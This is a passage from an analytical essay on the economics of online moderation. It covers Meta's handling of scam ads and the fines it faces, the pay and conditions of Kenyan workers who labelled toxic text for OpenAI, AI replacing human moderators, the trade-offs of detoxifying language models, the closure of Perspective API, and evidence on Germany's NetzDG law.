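| Pay 90% more | 1 | $37 |
| Pay 110% more, or a ban | 0 | $27 |

A penalty can therefore both reduce the number of scams and raise the platform's income. A company that chose the penalty only to maximise income would set it just below the level that drives out the last scammer, who can pay the most because he expects to take the most from his victims. A government that taxes a harmful product can use the revenue to compensate the people harmed, but here the platform keeps the money.

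Stone told Reuters that the penalties were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests in the following months found fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue overall. If so, Meta accepted a small loss to reduce scams, though probably a smaller one than it would have taken by banning the same advertisers. But in a lawsuit filed in May 2026, Santa Clara County in California alleges that charging these advertisers a premium both helps scammers and makes money from deception, according to BLB&G's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution* (2026).

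The objection is strongest where Meta already had good evidence against an advertiser. Beijing Tengze Technology was among Meta's 200 largest advertisers in the world. In 2024 Meta found that more than half of the company's ads broke its rules on deceptive practices, and it responded by charging the company more for ads. Meta says it later cut ties with the company. Reuters visited the company's registered address and found a residential street in a mountain town almost two hours from Beijing.

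### The China team

China blocks Facebook and Instagram at home but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. These companies brought Meta $18.4 billion in 2024, about 11% of its revenue. Meta calculated that about 19% of this money, more than $3 billion, came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content.

Eleven large agencies sell most of the ads, for a commission of roughly 10%. Meta gave these partners special protection. When its systems flagged one of their ads, the ad stayed up until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. Smaller agencies rented access to the protected accounts and passed it on to advertisers Meta had never dealt with.

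In 2024 Meta set up a team to deal with fraud from China. Over the second half of the year, banned ads fell from 19% to 9% of Meta's revenue from the country. Late in the year, after what staff described as an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", Meta asked the team to pause its work and then disbanded it. Meta also lifted a freeze on verifying new ad agencies. It soon found that newly verified agencies brought in $240 million a year, half of it from ads that broke its rules. By mid-2025 banned ads were back up to about 16% of revenue from China.

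Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and Zuckerberg did not order its closure. According to Stone, Zuckerberg told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China, and Meta brought back the freeze on new agencies in late 2024. Stone also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by well over 50% worldwide in 15 months.

The rise from 9% to 16% is hard to reconcile with a redoubled effort in China. Meta may have moved staff to places where they could prevent more harm, and the fall in user reports is some evidence for that. But reports are an imperfect measure, because people may stop filing them if nothing happens. In 2023, Meta's safety staff found that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

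Lost income is the more likely explanation. Cutting banned ads from China by ten percentage points for a full year would remove $1.8 billion of sales, which is about 1.1% of Meta's 2024 revenue and seven times the loss that a 0.15% guardrail would have allowed. In February 2025, managers dropped the goal of bringing Chinese ads up to the standard of the rest of the world and chose instead to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone attributed this decision to a focus on the highest-risk harms worldwide.

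Three months later, staff discussed 800 accounts they had found running $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a single month, most of it through accounts with partner protection. One person asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, and a colleague replied that "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts that brought in $2.8 million of the $28 million, but first wanted to check that colleagues responsible for growth did not object. Stone said the figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

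### Whether fines deter

Meta expected regulators to fine it up to $1 billion over scam ads. In November 2024 its staff compared possible penalties with the $3.5 billion that the riskier ads earned every six months, and concluded that the ads almost certainly earned more than any settlement would cost. They also wrote that Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent, rather than voluntarily vet more advertisers. Stone denied that this was company policy.

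A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the amount, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is greater than the gain from breaking the rules. Even a certain fine of $1 billion is far below $7 billion a year. The European Union can go much higher under its Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Meta reported revenue of $200.97 billion for 2025, so the maximum is

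0.06 × $200.97 billion = about $12.06 billion

If p is the chance of the full fine, then p × 12.06 must exceed 7, so p must be above about 58%. This threshold depends heavily on how much Meta would lose by stopping the ads.

| What Meta would give up | Amount | Chance of the full fine needed |
|---|---|---|
| One year's revenue from higher-risk scam ads | $7.0bn | 58% |
| One year's revenue at Amin's 3–4% | $4.9–6.6bn | 41–55% |
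| Profit on $7bn at Meta's average margin | $2.9bn | 24% |
| Two years' revenue from higher-risk scam ads | $14.0bn | more than 100% |

At Meta's 2025 operating margin of 41%, $7 billion in revenue yields about $2.9 billion in profit. Meta could lose more than that by removing the ads, because showing one more ad costs very little once the data centres exist. It could also lose less, because other advertisers would fill many of the empty slots. A European regulator can only make Meta clean up its European ads. If these brought in a quarter of the $7 billion, Meta would give up $1.75 billion in revenue a year, and a 15% chance of the full fine would outweigh that.

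The fine is also less of a deterrent because it may come only after years of income from the ads, and because actual fines have been far below the maximum. The largest that PPC Land, a trade news site, mentions are €120 million against X in December 2025 and €200 million against the shopping platform Temu in May 2026. Regulators must also find the scams before they can act on them. In Japan, Meta's staff learned which words officials typed into its public library of ads, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. Stone said there was nothing misleading about this because the ads also disappeared from the platforms. But the practice directed effort to the ads that regulators were most likely to find.

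Taiwan's penalty changed Meta's behaviour. Taiwan told Meta to verify the identity of all advertisers or pay $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply. Unlike a single capped fine, a charge for each ad gives a company a reason to stop the next one, however many it has already shown. Taiwan ended up fining Meta only about $590,000 in 2025. Its digital ministry says that investment scam ads fell by 96%, though the ministry had also begun scanning ads itself. Meta's systems showed the blocked ads more often in other countries, which moved some of the harm there and earned back much of the lost income.

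Verifying every advertiser worldwide would prevent this displacement. Reuters reported that Meta estimated the cost at about $2 billion, plus the loss of up to 4.8% of its total revenue from advertisers it would have to turn away, or up to $7.9 billion based on 2024 revenue. Meta planned to announce such a policy in 2025 and then cancelled it. In March 2026 Meta set a goal for verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%, with the rest coming from low-risk businesses. The share had been 55% in 2024, so the expansion probably began before the Reuters reports. Still, the new goal would bring Meta close to the universal verification it had resisted because of the cost.

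American courts may now be a greater threat to Meta than the fines it expected in 2024. In October 2026 Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads. The state alleges that Meta continued its practices because they brought in substantial revenue (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). It wants penalties for each violation, refunds for consumers and the surrender of Meta's gains (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*). Meta called the suit "unfounded". The penalties matter because surrendering the gains would not be enough to deter a company that expects to escape punishment some of the time. The day before Rhode Island sued, a judge in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, roughly twice the maximum European fine, in a case about misleading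 consumers on privacy.

### The European Commission's case

The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, opened its investigation of Meta in April 2024. On 3 December 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the law by failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam ads. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) reports millions of deceptive ads, which people in the EU saw billions of times.

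The Commission found that Meta had not properly assessed how likely or how serious the scams were, including those that use common tactics such as AI-generated videos of public figures recommending an investment. The risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk reports. The Commission also found that Meta lacked adequate measures to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk, and adequate tools for users to report them. It wants Meta to identify who is behind each ad, for instance by verifying advertisers, and to give human reviewers enough training and resources. Its other suggestions include sharing warning signs with banks.

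Meta can now inspect the evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to the 6% maximum. ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings. The company said that it fights scams because they hurt the people and businesses that use its services, and that over the past year it had removed 159 million scam ads and 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams. The removal count cannot settle the dispute because it leaves out the ads that Meta missed and how often people saw an ad before Meta removed it.

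## Toxicity labelling and the people paid to do it

Platforms and AI companies buy much of the labelling for their toxicity classifiers from contractors in low-wage countries. An AI company can use the classifier to remove toxic documents from a model's training data, or to check the model's replies before users see them.

OpenAI needed a toxicity classifier in 2021. Its language model GPT-3 wrote fluently but was hard to sell because it sometimes produced violent, sexist and racist remarks, according to Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), an investigation for TIME magazine. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to pay for detoxification, since customers would notice toxic output, though they would not see who had labelled the text or on what terms.

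### OpenAI's contract with Sama

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, with Sama, a San Francisco company that employs data labellers in Kenya, Uganda and India. About three dozen workers in Kenya worked in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages, some of which described child abuse, torture and suicide in graphic detail. One labeller told Perrigo that he had recurring visions after reading one of the passages. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred.

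OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the price also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. It disputed much of what the workers said about their conditions.

| | Workers and internal documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2.00 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
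| Counselling | Rare; two workers said they could only attend group sessions | Individual and group sessions, with therapists available at any time |

The quota matters for the quality of the labels as well as for the workers. A nine-hour shift leaves 2.2 minutes for each of 250 passages, or 7.7 minutes for each of 70. Some passages were well over 1,000 words long, and reading 1,000 words takes about four minutes at 250 words a minute. On the workers' figures, nobody could have read many passages of that length carefully.

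The contracts ended eight months early, after Sama began a separate pilot project for OpenAI in February 2022 to collect sexual and violent images. Sama delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, and a billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had mentioned illegal categories only after the work began, and that Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them.

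Managers gave the workers a different explanation, that the OpenAI work was ending because of a TIME article, published on 14 February, about Sama's treatment of Facebook moderators. Three days later, Sama's chief executive wrote to senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. The timing fits either explanation. Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid projects, and others lost their jobs. A year later Sama gave up all content moderation, including a $3.9 million contract with Facebook, and cut about 200 jobs in Nairobi.

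### Why the labels are cheap

OpenAI could easily have afforded higher wages. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours of work. Raising take-home pay by $1.32 for each of those hours, enough to double the lowest wage, would have cost about $21,000 before tax. By January 2023, OpenAI was reportedly discussing an investment that would value it at $29 billion.

One reason to pay so little is that the buyer cannot easily see what better pay would get it. OpenAI could count labels but could not check whether a worker had read each passage to the end. Comparing several people's labels is of limited help, because careful readers also disagree. When researchers at the AI company DeepMind had at least three people rate each machine-written text in a set, the raters' agreement was about 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One Sama worker asked OpenAI how to label a story in which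 a character's consent was ambiguous, and the document Perrigo saw records no answer. Sama paid commission for both speed and accuracy, but speed is much easier to measure, which is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described.

Competition between contractors makes this worse. At the contract price, a label costs $1.61 if a worker does 70 a shift and $0.45 if she does 250. A contractor that gives its staff time to read and recover looks 3.6 times as expensive to a client who can't tell careful labels from rushed ones. OpenAI said it set no productivity targets, but it would not need to if contractors expected clients to compare costs. Perrigo doesn't report any rival bids, so it is unclear how strongly price competition shaped this contract.

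The contract also leaves out most of the harm to workers. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. Sama paid a bonus of about $70 a month for explicit material, on top of a basic salary of about $170, but a bonus compensates workers for the harm only if they can foresee it when they accept the job and have other work to turn to. When Sama announced the cancellation, one worker objected that the job was "a way to provide for our families".

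A lawsuit or a union could make the price of labelling reflect more of the harm to workers. Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* credits Perrigo's Facebook investigation with leading to a lawsuit against the company in Kenya and a successful vote by workers to unionise. A suit against the client matters more than one against the contractor, because the client decides how much to spend and usually has far more money to pay damages. A union can resist high quotas, but it has less bargaining power if the client can take the work elsewhere. In February 2026 Meta abruptly ended a major contract and left more than 1,000 Kenyan annotators without jobs, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026).

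Bad publicity has pushed some contractors to leave content moderation instead of improving its working conditions. Sama left after Cognizant, another large contractor. Leaving protects a contractor's reputation, but somebody still has to do the work, and Platformer's *The content moderation problem that isn't going away* concludes that nobody has a good answer to the workers' suffering.

### Replacing moderators with AI

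Language models increasingly do this work. Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would rely less on outside contractors and use more advanced AI to enforce its rules. The contractors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a free toxicity scorer that Google is closing, notes that other platforms have also cut moderation staff since 2024.

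By June 2026, language models at Meta handled about half of the review requests that had previously gone to people, and the company planned to raise the share above 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* relays these figures from the Financial Times, which expected the switch to language models to save Meta billions of dollars a year.

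Meta disputes that cost is the motive and points to accuracy. In its tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. For sexual solicitation of adults, Meta said its AI caught twice as much as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system found 5,000 attempts a day to steal people's login details that no review team had caught. These are Meta's own tests, and it has a large financial stake in the result, but the gains are plausible. A model can quickly check a login from a new place, a changed password and an edited profile together, while a person who looks at each change separately may see nothing wrong.

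*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that some employees gave the Guardian a different account. They said that some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size, that the AI often removed harmless posts, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. These employees have reasons to be critical, since their colleagues are losing their jobs, but what they describe could happen even if Meta's accuracy figures are right. A platform that makes 13% fewer mistakes but has half as many people to handle complaints may leave more mistakes uncorrected.

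Meta has a strong incentive to move fast because it keeps the savings, while a user whose post is removed by mistake bears most of the harm. Meta had promised to introduce each system only once it consistently did better than the current method. If accuracy alone decided the timing, the share of work done by AI would rise at different times for different languages and kinds of content, as each passed the test. A company-wide target with a deadline would suggest that the aim was to cut costs. The reported plan partly fits both explanations, since it covers only "some content types" but has an end-of-year deadline.

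AI moderation still depends on human judgement. Meta trained its moderation models partly on decisions that human reviewers had made on appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. As slang and scams change, the company will need new human decisions to train and test the models. Meta says people will still train and evaluate the systems, and will play a key part in appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police. Demand for labelling is also moving towards specialists. RMIT cites the Economist's finding that advertisements for annotators with PhDs are now fairly common. The change spares many people from reading descriptions of abuse all day but also takes away their income.

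### What a detoxified model loses

Cheap labels would matter less if developers could correct their effects later. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) tested what happens when a toxicity classifier shapes a language model. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. That is small by current standards, so the drawbacks they measured may differ in size in today's commercial models.

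They tried three methods. The first scored every training document with Perspective, the scorer that Google is closing, and deleted those above a threshold before training. The second filtered the model's replies with a separate classifier. The model wrote up to four replies and stopped when one scored low enough. The third, called PPLM, adjusted the model's internal calculations as it wrote to make its wording less toxic. To measure the results, they had each model continue a prompt 25 times and recorded how often at least one continuation scored as toxic.

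| Method | Training documents kept | Toxic result after a toxic prompt | Toxic result after a harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| Mild data filter | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| Strongest data filter | 22% | 41% | 17% |
| Reply filter | 100% | 31% | 5% |
| Strongest data filter and reply filter | 22% | 8% | 1% |

The reply filter worked well, but it can require up to four times as much computing for each reply. The data filter requires no extra computing when the model is in use, but it makes the model worse at predicting text. Researchers measure this with loss, which is −ln *p* averaged over a large amount of text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word or part of a word that came next. On text with low toxicity scores, the strongest filter raised the loss from 2.30 to 2.47, so the typical value of *p* fell from e^(−2.30), or 10.0%, to e^(−2.47), or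 8.5%. On toxic text it fell from 7.3% to 3.0%.

Overall, the model trained with the strongest filter predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model with less than a third as many parameters, a drop that a developer who had paid to train the larger model would notice. The mild filter reduced performance far less, raising the loss on text with low toxicity scores only to 2.33. Human raters also found little difference in how grammatical or comprehensible the models' writing was. A company therefore has good reason to filter lightly but much less reason to filter more.

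The damage was also uneven. Before filtering, the model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but afterwards it did worse on text about the women. Among ethnic groups, its predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. Filtering also hurt predictions of tweets in African-American English more than predictions of tweets in the dialect of white Americans. This is probably because toxicity classifiers react to dialect and to words that name a group, even in harmless text. The filter then deletes those documents, so the model learns less about the people in them.

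The usual measure can miss this kind of harm. Suppose a filter checks finished replies and lets every possible reply through with a probability of at least ε. Each reply then remains at least ε times as likely as before, so for a reply of *n* tokens (words or parts of words) the loss per token rises by at most

−(ln ε) / n

A filter that blocked 99% of replies mentioning actresses would raise the loss on a 100-token reply by no more than ln(100)/100, or about 0.046. This is about a quarter of the increase that the strongest data filter caused on text with low toxicity scores. An engineer who watched only the loss could easily miss that the model almost never wrote about actresses.

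Welbl and colleagues then asked people to rate the models' writing. The ratings confirmed that detoxification reduces toxicity, but people judged most of the continuations that still scored high on Perspective after strong detoxification to be harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the most heavily filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5. Perspective also scored that model's continuations of African-American English as more toxic than its continuations of white Americans' dialect, while human raters found similar levels of toxicity in both.

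A team whose target is a low Perspective score could therefore keep filtering long after it had removed most of the real toxicity, and lose more text about minorities with each pass. A team that wanted to stop early could also cite the low score as proof that the work was done. Checking properly means paying people to read the output, a cost the classifier was supposed to save.

Two methods with similar scores can also change a model in different ways. In *Let the Models Respond*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2023) detoxified two small open models using two methods. One trained the models on calm replies to hate speech, and the other rewarded them for replies that a classifier rated as harmless. Both methods cut toxic replies to difficult prompts by 20% to 31%. Training on example replies made the models draw more evenly on the whole prompt, while the reward method barely changed which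 parts they relied on. Toxicity scores can't settle whether one method is safer in practice, and that question remains open.

### Languages other than English

Welbl and colleagues tested only English, where labelled data is plentiful. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Perspective made the opposite error in German, rating text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. A platform that relied on these scores would leave up abuse in Hindi and take down harmless posts in German. Outsiders can measure such gaps but cannot explain them, because Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, did not publish who had labelled the text or how.

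Such gaps last partly because of money. A company has to pay for labels, tests and reviewers in every language, but it earns far more from speakers of some languages than others. Where advertisers pay little to reach people, a better classifier earns the company little, however much violence or abuse it might prevent.

Language models make it cheaper to add a language, because much of what they learn in one carries over to others. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. Its employees told the Guardian that the AI has particular trouble with nuance outside English. Meta's announcement reports 13% fewer mistakes overall but gives no error rates by language, so both its figure and the employees' account could be true.

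An invented example shows how. Suppose human reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong in every language, and that nine-tenths of decisions concern a few widely spoken ones. The AI makes mistakes in 7.5% of those and 19.5% of the rest. Its overall error rate is

0.9 × 7.5% + 0.1 × 19.5% = 8.7%

which is 13% lower than the human rate, even though mistakes in the smaller languages have almost doubled. A company that judges its moderation by the average would count this as progress.

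### The end of Perspective

Shared tools could spread the cost of labelling across everyone who needs it. Perspective, which Jigsaw offered free from 2017, did this for almost a decade. At its peak it scored 500 million texts a day, and The New York Times and other publishers used it for their comment sections. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including 29 that used it to filter training text and 61 that used it to test what language models write.

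Jigsaw still runs the service but will close it on 31 December 2026, and it will not help users move to a replacement. On the *Perspective API* website, Jigsaw says that AI has advanced, that there is less demand for a separate toxicity tool, and that it wants to work on new challenges. The service may also have been vulnerable because it was a public good. Google paid the whole cost, while publishers, universities and rival AI companies shared the benefits. Because the service was free, it also discouraged competitors, so there was no obvious successor when Google lost interest.

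Relying on one company's tool caused problems even before the closure. Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions, so the same text could get a different score a few months later. When researchers rescored a popular set of test prompts, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, although their text had not changed. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a well-known benchmark. A model could have appeared to become safer, or less safe, even if its developer had not changed it.

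Developers used Perspective both to filter training text and to grade the finished models. If it wrongly treats a dialect as toxic, the filter removes text in that dialect, and models then score better for not producing it. Hartmann and colleagues argue that a tool for measuring models should be independent of the tools that shape them.

For many website owners, the closure may not matter much. Discourse, which makes forum software, recommends that its customers switch to general language models, which it describes as more flexible and cheaper. Researchers have a harder problem because they need a measure that stays the same for years. Detoxify, the free classifier in the browser experiment, learned from data that Jigsaw had released and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI offers a free moderation service, but it can change the model without changing the name. Llama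 Guard and ShieldGemma are classifiers that users can download and keep, which prevents unannounced changes. However, each user writes the rules that the classifier applies, so two studies can measure different things under the same label.

Hartmann and colleagues want academic societies to set up a permanent group to maintain shared tools, funded by several institutions so that the work doesn't end if one leaves. One precedent is Dynabench, a testing platform that Meta started and handed over to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022. But they don't estimate what a successor to Perspective would cost, and they acknowledge that research grants run out long before such a tool stops needing maintenance. Universities also reward new papers more than upkeep. In the meantime, Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers will be able to compare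 new classifiers with Perspective on those texts, but they won't be able to get Perspective scores for anything written after it closes.

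## What hate-speech and platform laws get staffed

The threat of a fine can make it worthwhile for a platform to moderate a language or kind of abuse that matters little to its income. The failures that authorities can fine determine what the platform pays for. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG) required platforms to answer users' complaints by a deadline, so they needed reviewers. The European Union's Digital Services Act covers how a platform manages risk as a whole and lets outsiders check that work, so platforms also need analysts, lawyers and data engineers.

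### A deadline for each complaint

More than 1.3 million refugees entered Germany in 2015 and 2016, and attacks on refugees rose sharply. Facebook, Twitter and Google promised the justice minister, Heiko Maas, that they would remove hate speech promptly. Some months later he concluded that the companies were not taking complaints seriously enough and drafted a law with fines of up to €50 million (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024, *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*). The fines applied from January 2018.

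The law covered social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany. After a complaint, a platform had 24 hours to remove a plainly illegal post and seven days to decide a harder case. It also had to publish a report on its complaints every six months. According to Andres and Slivko (2021), in *Combating Online Hate Speech*, the authorities could fine a platform for faulty reporting or for a systematic failure to handle complaints properly. They could not fine it for one wrong decision. By September 2021 only one fine had taken legal effect, €5 million against Facebook for an erroneous report.

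A platform therefore had reason to pay for complaint reviewers, people who knew German criminal law, and someone to compile the report. It had no duty to look for illegal posts that nobody had complained about.

An invented example shows how a deadline affects staffing. A platform receives 2,000 complaints on a normal day and 6,000 on one day a month, perhaps after a terrorist attack. Each reviewer can decide 200 a day. Without a deadline, 11 reviewers are enough, though they take almost three weeks to clear the busy day's backlog. To decide every complaint within 24 hours, the platform needs 30 reviewers on the busy day. Instead of adding reviewers, it could tell the 11 to work nearly three times as fast, or miss the deadline once a month and argue that the failure is not systematic.

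A platform can save even more if fewer people complain. To report a post under the law, a Twitter user in Germany had to name the section of the criminal code it broke and acknowledge that a wrongful report violated Twitter's rules. In ZEW's *Legislation Effective Against Hate Speech on the Internet*, Slivko says this made reporting a risk for the user. It also spared Twitter the work of reviewing complaints that users gave up on.

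*New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate* criticises the law for relying on complaints and ignoring the algorithms that recommend hateful material. The civil society groups interviewed for the paper thought the law had done little to reduce online hate. Studies that measured posts directly found a modest effect.

### Slightly milder tweets

Andres and Slivko compared Twitter followers of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) with followers of its Austrian counterpart, the FPÖ. Both groups write in German, but the law applied only in Germany. The sample had 602 users in Germany and 735 elsewhere, mostly in Austria. Between mid-2016 and mid-2019, they wrote about 160,000 tweets on migration and religion, which Perspective scored from 0 to 100.

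The average toxicity score fell from 45.4 to 42.0 in Germany after the law took effect, while in the comparison group it rose from 40.3 to 42.8. The difference between the two changes is

(42.0 − 45.4) − (42.8 − 40.3) = −5.9 points

Some of this could have come from a change in who was tweeting. Andres and Slivko therefore looked at how each person's tweets changed, and controlled for the month, elections and terrorist attacks. That reduced the estimated effect to −2.15 points.

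| Type of language | Average score | Effect of the law | Standard error | Change from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe toxicity | 30.0 | −1.89 | 0.68 | −6% |
| Toxicity | 42.8 | −2.15 | 0.54 | −5% |
| Attacks on a group's identity | 57.4 | −2.63 | 0.81 | −5% |
| Insults | 37.2 | −2.18 | 0.55 | −6% |
| Profanity | 20.5 | −1.33 | 0.50 | −6% |
| Threats | 34.7 | −0.76 | 0.71 | −2% |

Only the result for threats, which Perspective detects less well, could easily be due to chance. The number of tweets that were very likely to be identity attacks fell by 11%, or about one tweet per user every three months. Tweets on other subjects did not change. Andres and Slivko also found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if the law had begun a year earlier, which is what we would expect if the law caused the fall.

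Jiménez Durán and his co-authors compared groups of German-language users, using tweets that contained the German word for refugee. After the law, tweets by AfD followers became 5% less toxic relative to other people's. Tweets by users who had previously been in the most toxic quarter became 19% less toxic, but this figure may be too high because people selected for unusually toxic tweets tend to move back towards the average even without a law. The 5% estimate avoids that problem and matches the result of the Austrian comparison, although the two studies are not fully independent because both drew on AfD followers on Twitter.

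Neither study measured how many moderators Twitter employed. Both used tweets that were still online when the researchers collected them, so the average could have fallen because Twitter removed the worst tweets or because people wrote milder ones. Andres and Slivko think people censored themselves. Twitter said the law had not led it to delete more, since its own rules already covered most of the illegal content. If users became more careful, the law reduced hate without Twitter having to hire many people.

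### Fewer attacks on refugees

Jiménez Durán and colleagues also tested whether the law reduced violence. They used records of 10,080 anti-refugee incidents, mostly damage to refugees' homes, and estimated how many followers the AfD's Facebook page had in each of 4,466 municipalities. If online hate contributes to attacks, the law should have reduced attacks more where more people had been reading hateful posts. Attacks fell further in those places, by 1% for each additional standard deviation in AfD followers per head. Before the law, attacks had followed similar trends in municipalities with many followers and those with few.

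The effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, and surveys showed no improvement in attitudes towards refugees. The most likely explanation is that the law made it harder to organise attacks online.

The 1% figure compares places within Germany and does not give the law's total effect. To estimate the total, the researchers built a weighted average of 21 other countries whose hate crime had followed a similar path to Germany's before the law. After the law, Germany had 0.03 fewer hate crimes per 10,000 people than this average each year, or about 250 fewer among its 83 million people. This estimate is less certain, because few of those countries had a refugee influx like Germany's, and some of the later fall might have happened without the law.

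The usual argument for a fine is that none of this benefit appears in a platform's accounts. But the platforms may have gained too. The number of people using Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube in Germany rose by 8.1% relative to other websites and other countries. That is compatible with the browser experiment if toxic posts hold existing users' attention but put others off joining. The comparison websites were Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia, however, so the 8.1% could include other changes that affected only social media in Germany. Even if the gain is real, it may not cover the reviewers' wages.

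### Did platforms remove too much?

The main objection to the German law was that platforms would delete legal posts to be safe. Suppose a post earns a platform one cent, and leaving an illegal post up costs it €10 in expected fines. If *p* is the chance that the post is illegal, removal pays when

p × €10 > €0.01

so the platform should remove any post with more than a 0.1% chance of being illegal. Careful review makes this worse, because a reviewer's time costs far more than one cent. German lawmakers tried to avoid the problem by fining only systematic failures, which makes the expected fine for any single post very small.

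Twitter, at least, did not delete tweets en masse. In Jiménez Durán's reporting experiment, it deleted 3.5% of the hateful tweets he reported and 2.1% of those he did not, according to Andres and Slivko. They also cite research finding that most reports under the law led to no removal. The number of tweets about refugees did not drop after the law, and Jiménez Durán and his co-authors found no increase in talk about censorship.

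A later study suggests that Twitter removed too little hate speech. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) rechecked a set of labelled tweets after five months. Twitter had removed hateful tweets only slightly more often than other tweets and showed no sign of prioritizing the most severe ones, though the sample contained too few hateful tweets to reveal a small difference.

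However, a platform can leave most hate speech up and still delete many legal posts. The University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter* reports that the German government could not rule out such deletions in its 2020 evaluation because it lacked data on the quality of the platforms' decisions. Platforms usually checked a reported post against their own rules first, and against German law only if it passed. Their rules can be broader than the criminal code, and removing a post under them carried less legal risk. The law could therefore lead platforms to delete legal posts that were not counted in the figures for removals under it.

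People also seem to have changed what they talked about. After the law, the most toxic users wrote less about rape and terrorism in connection with refugees. Some of the missing tweets were probably incitement and others may have been lawful opinion, but toxicity scores don't separate the two. In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, Müller and Schwarz (2025) accept that removing posts may distort online speech, and they recommend clear, narrow rules based on existing law. Most of this evidence comes from Twitter, so it is unclear whether Facebook or YouTube removed too much.

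### Staff cuts at Twitter

Twitter laid off thousands of content moderators after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, despite the German law. Andres and Slivko link the cuts to a German lawsuit over Twitter's alleged failure to remove illegal posts in time. The company saved the wages immediately, but the authorities would have needed time to prove a systematic failure before fining it.

*Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023) followed people who posted hateful tweets in October and November 2022. The share of hate speech in their tweets quadrupled immediately after Musk bought Twitter, then fell, but often stayed above the previous month's peaks. The total number of hateful tweets also rose. The speed of the increase suggests that many users were reacting to the new owner, but the study cannot show how much the loss of moderators contributed to it.

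### What the EU can fine

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), they must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content and harm to minors. They must also undergo independent audits, keep a public archive of advertisements, give researchers access to data and set up an independent compliance department. In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of services covered.

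The Commission judges how a platform manages risks across its whole service, so one illegal post is unlikely to lead to a fine. Fines can reach 6% of turnover, which for Meta is more than 200 times the German law's maximum of €50 million.

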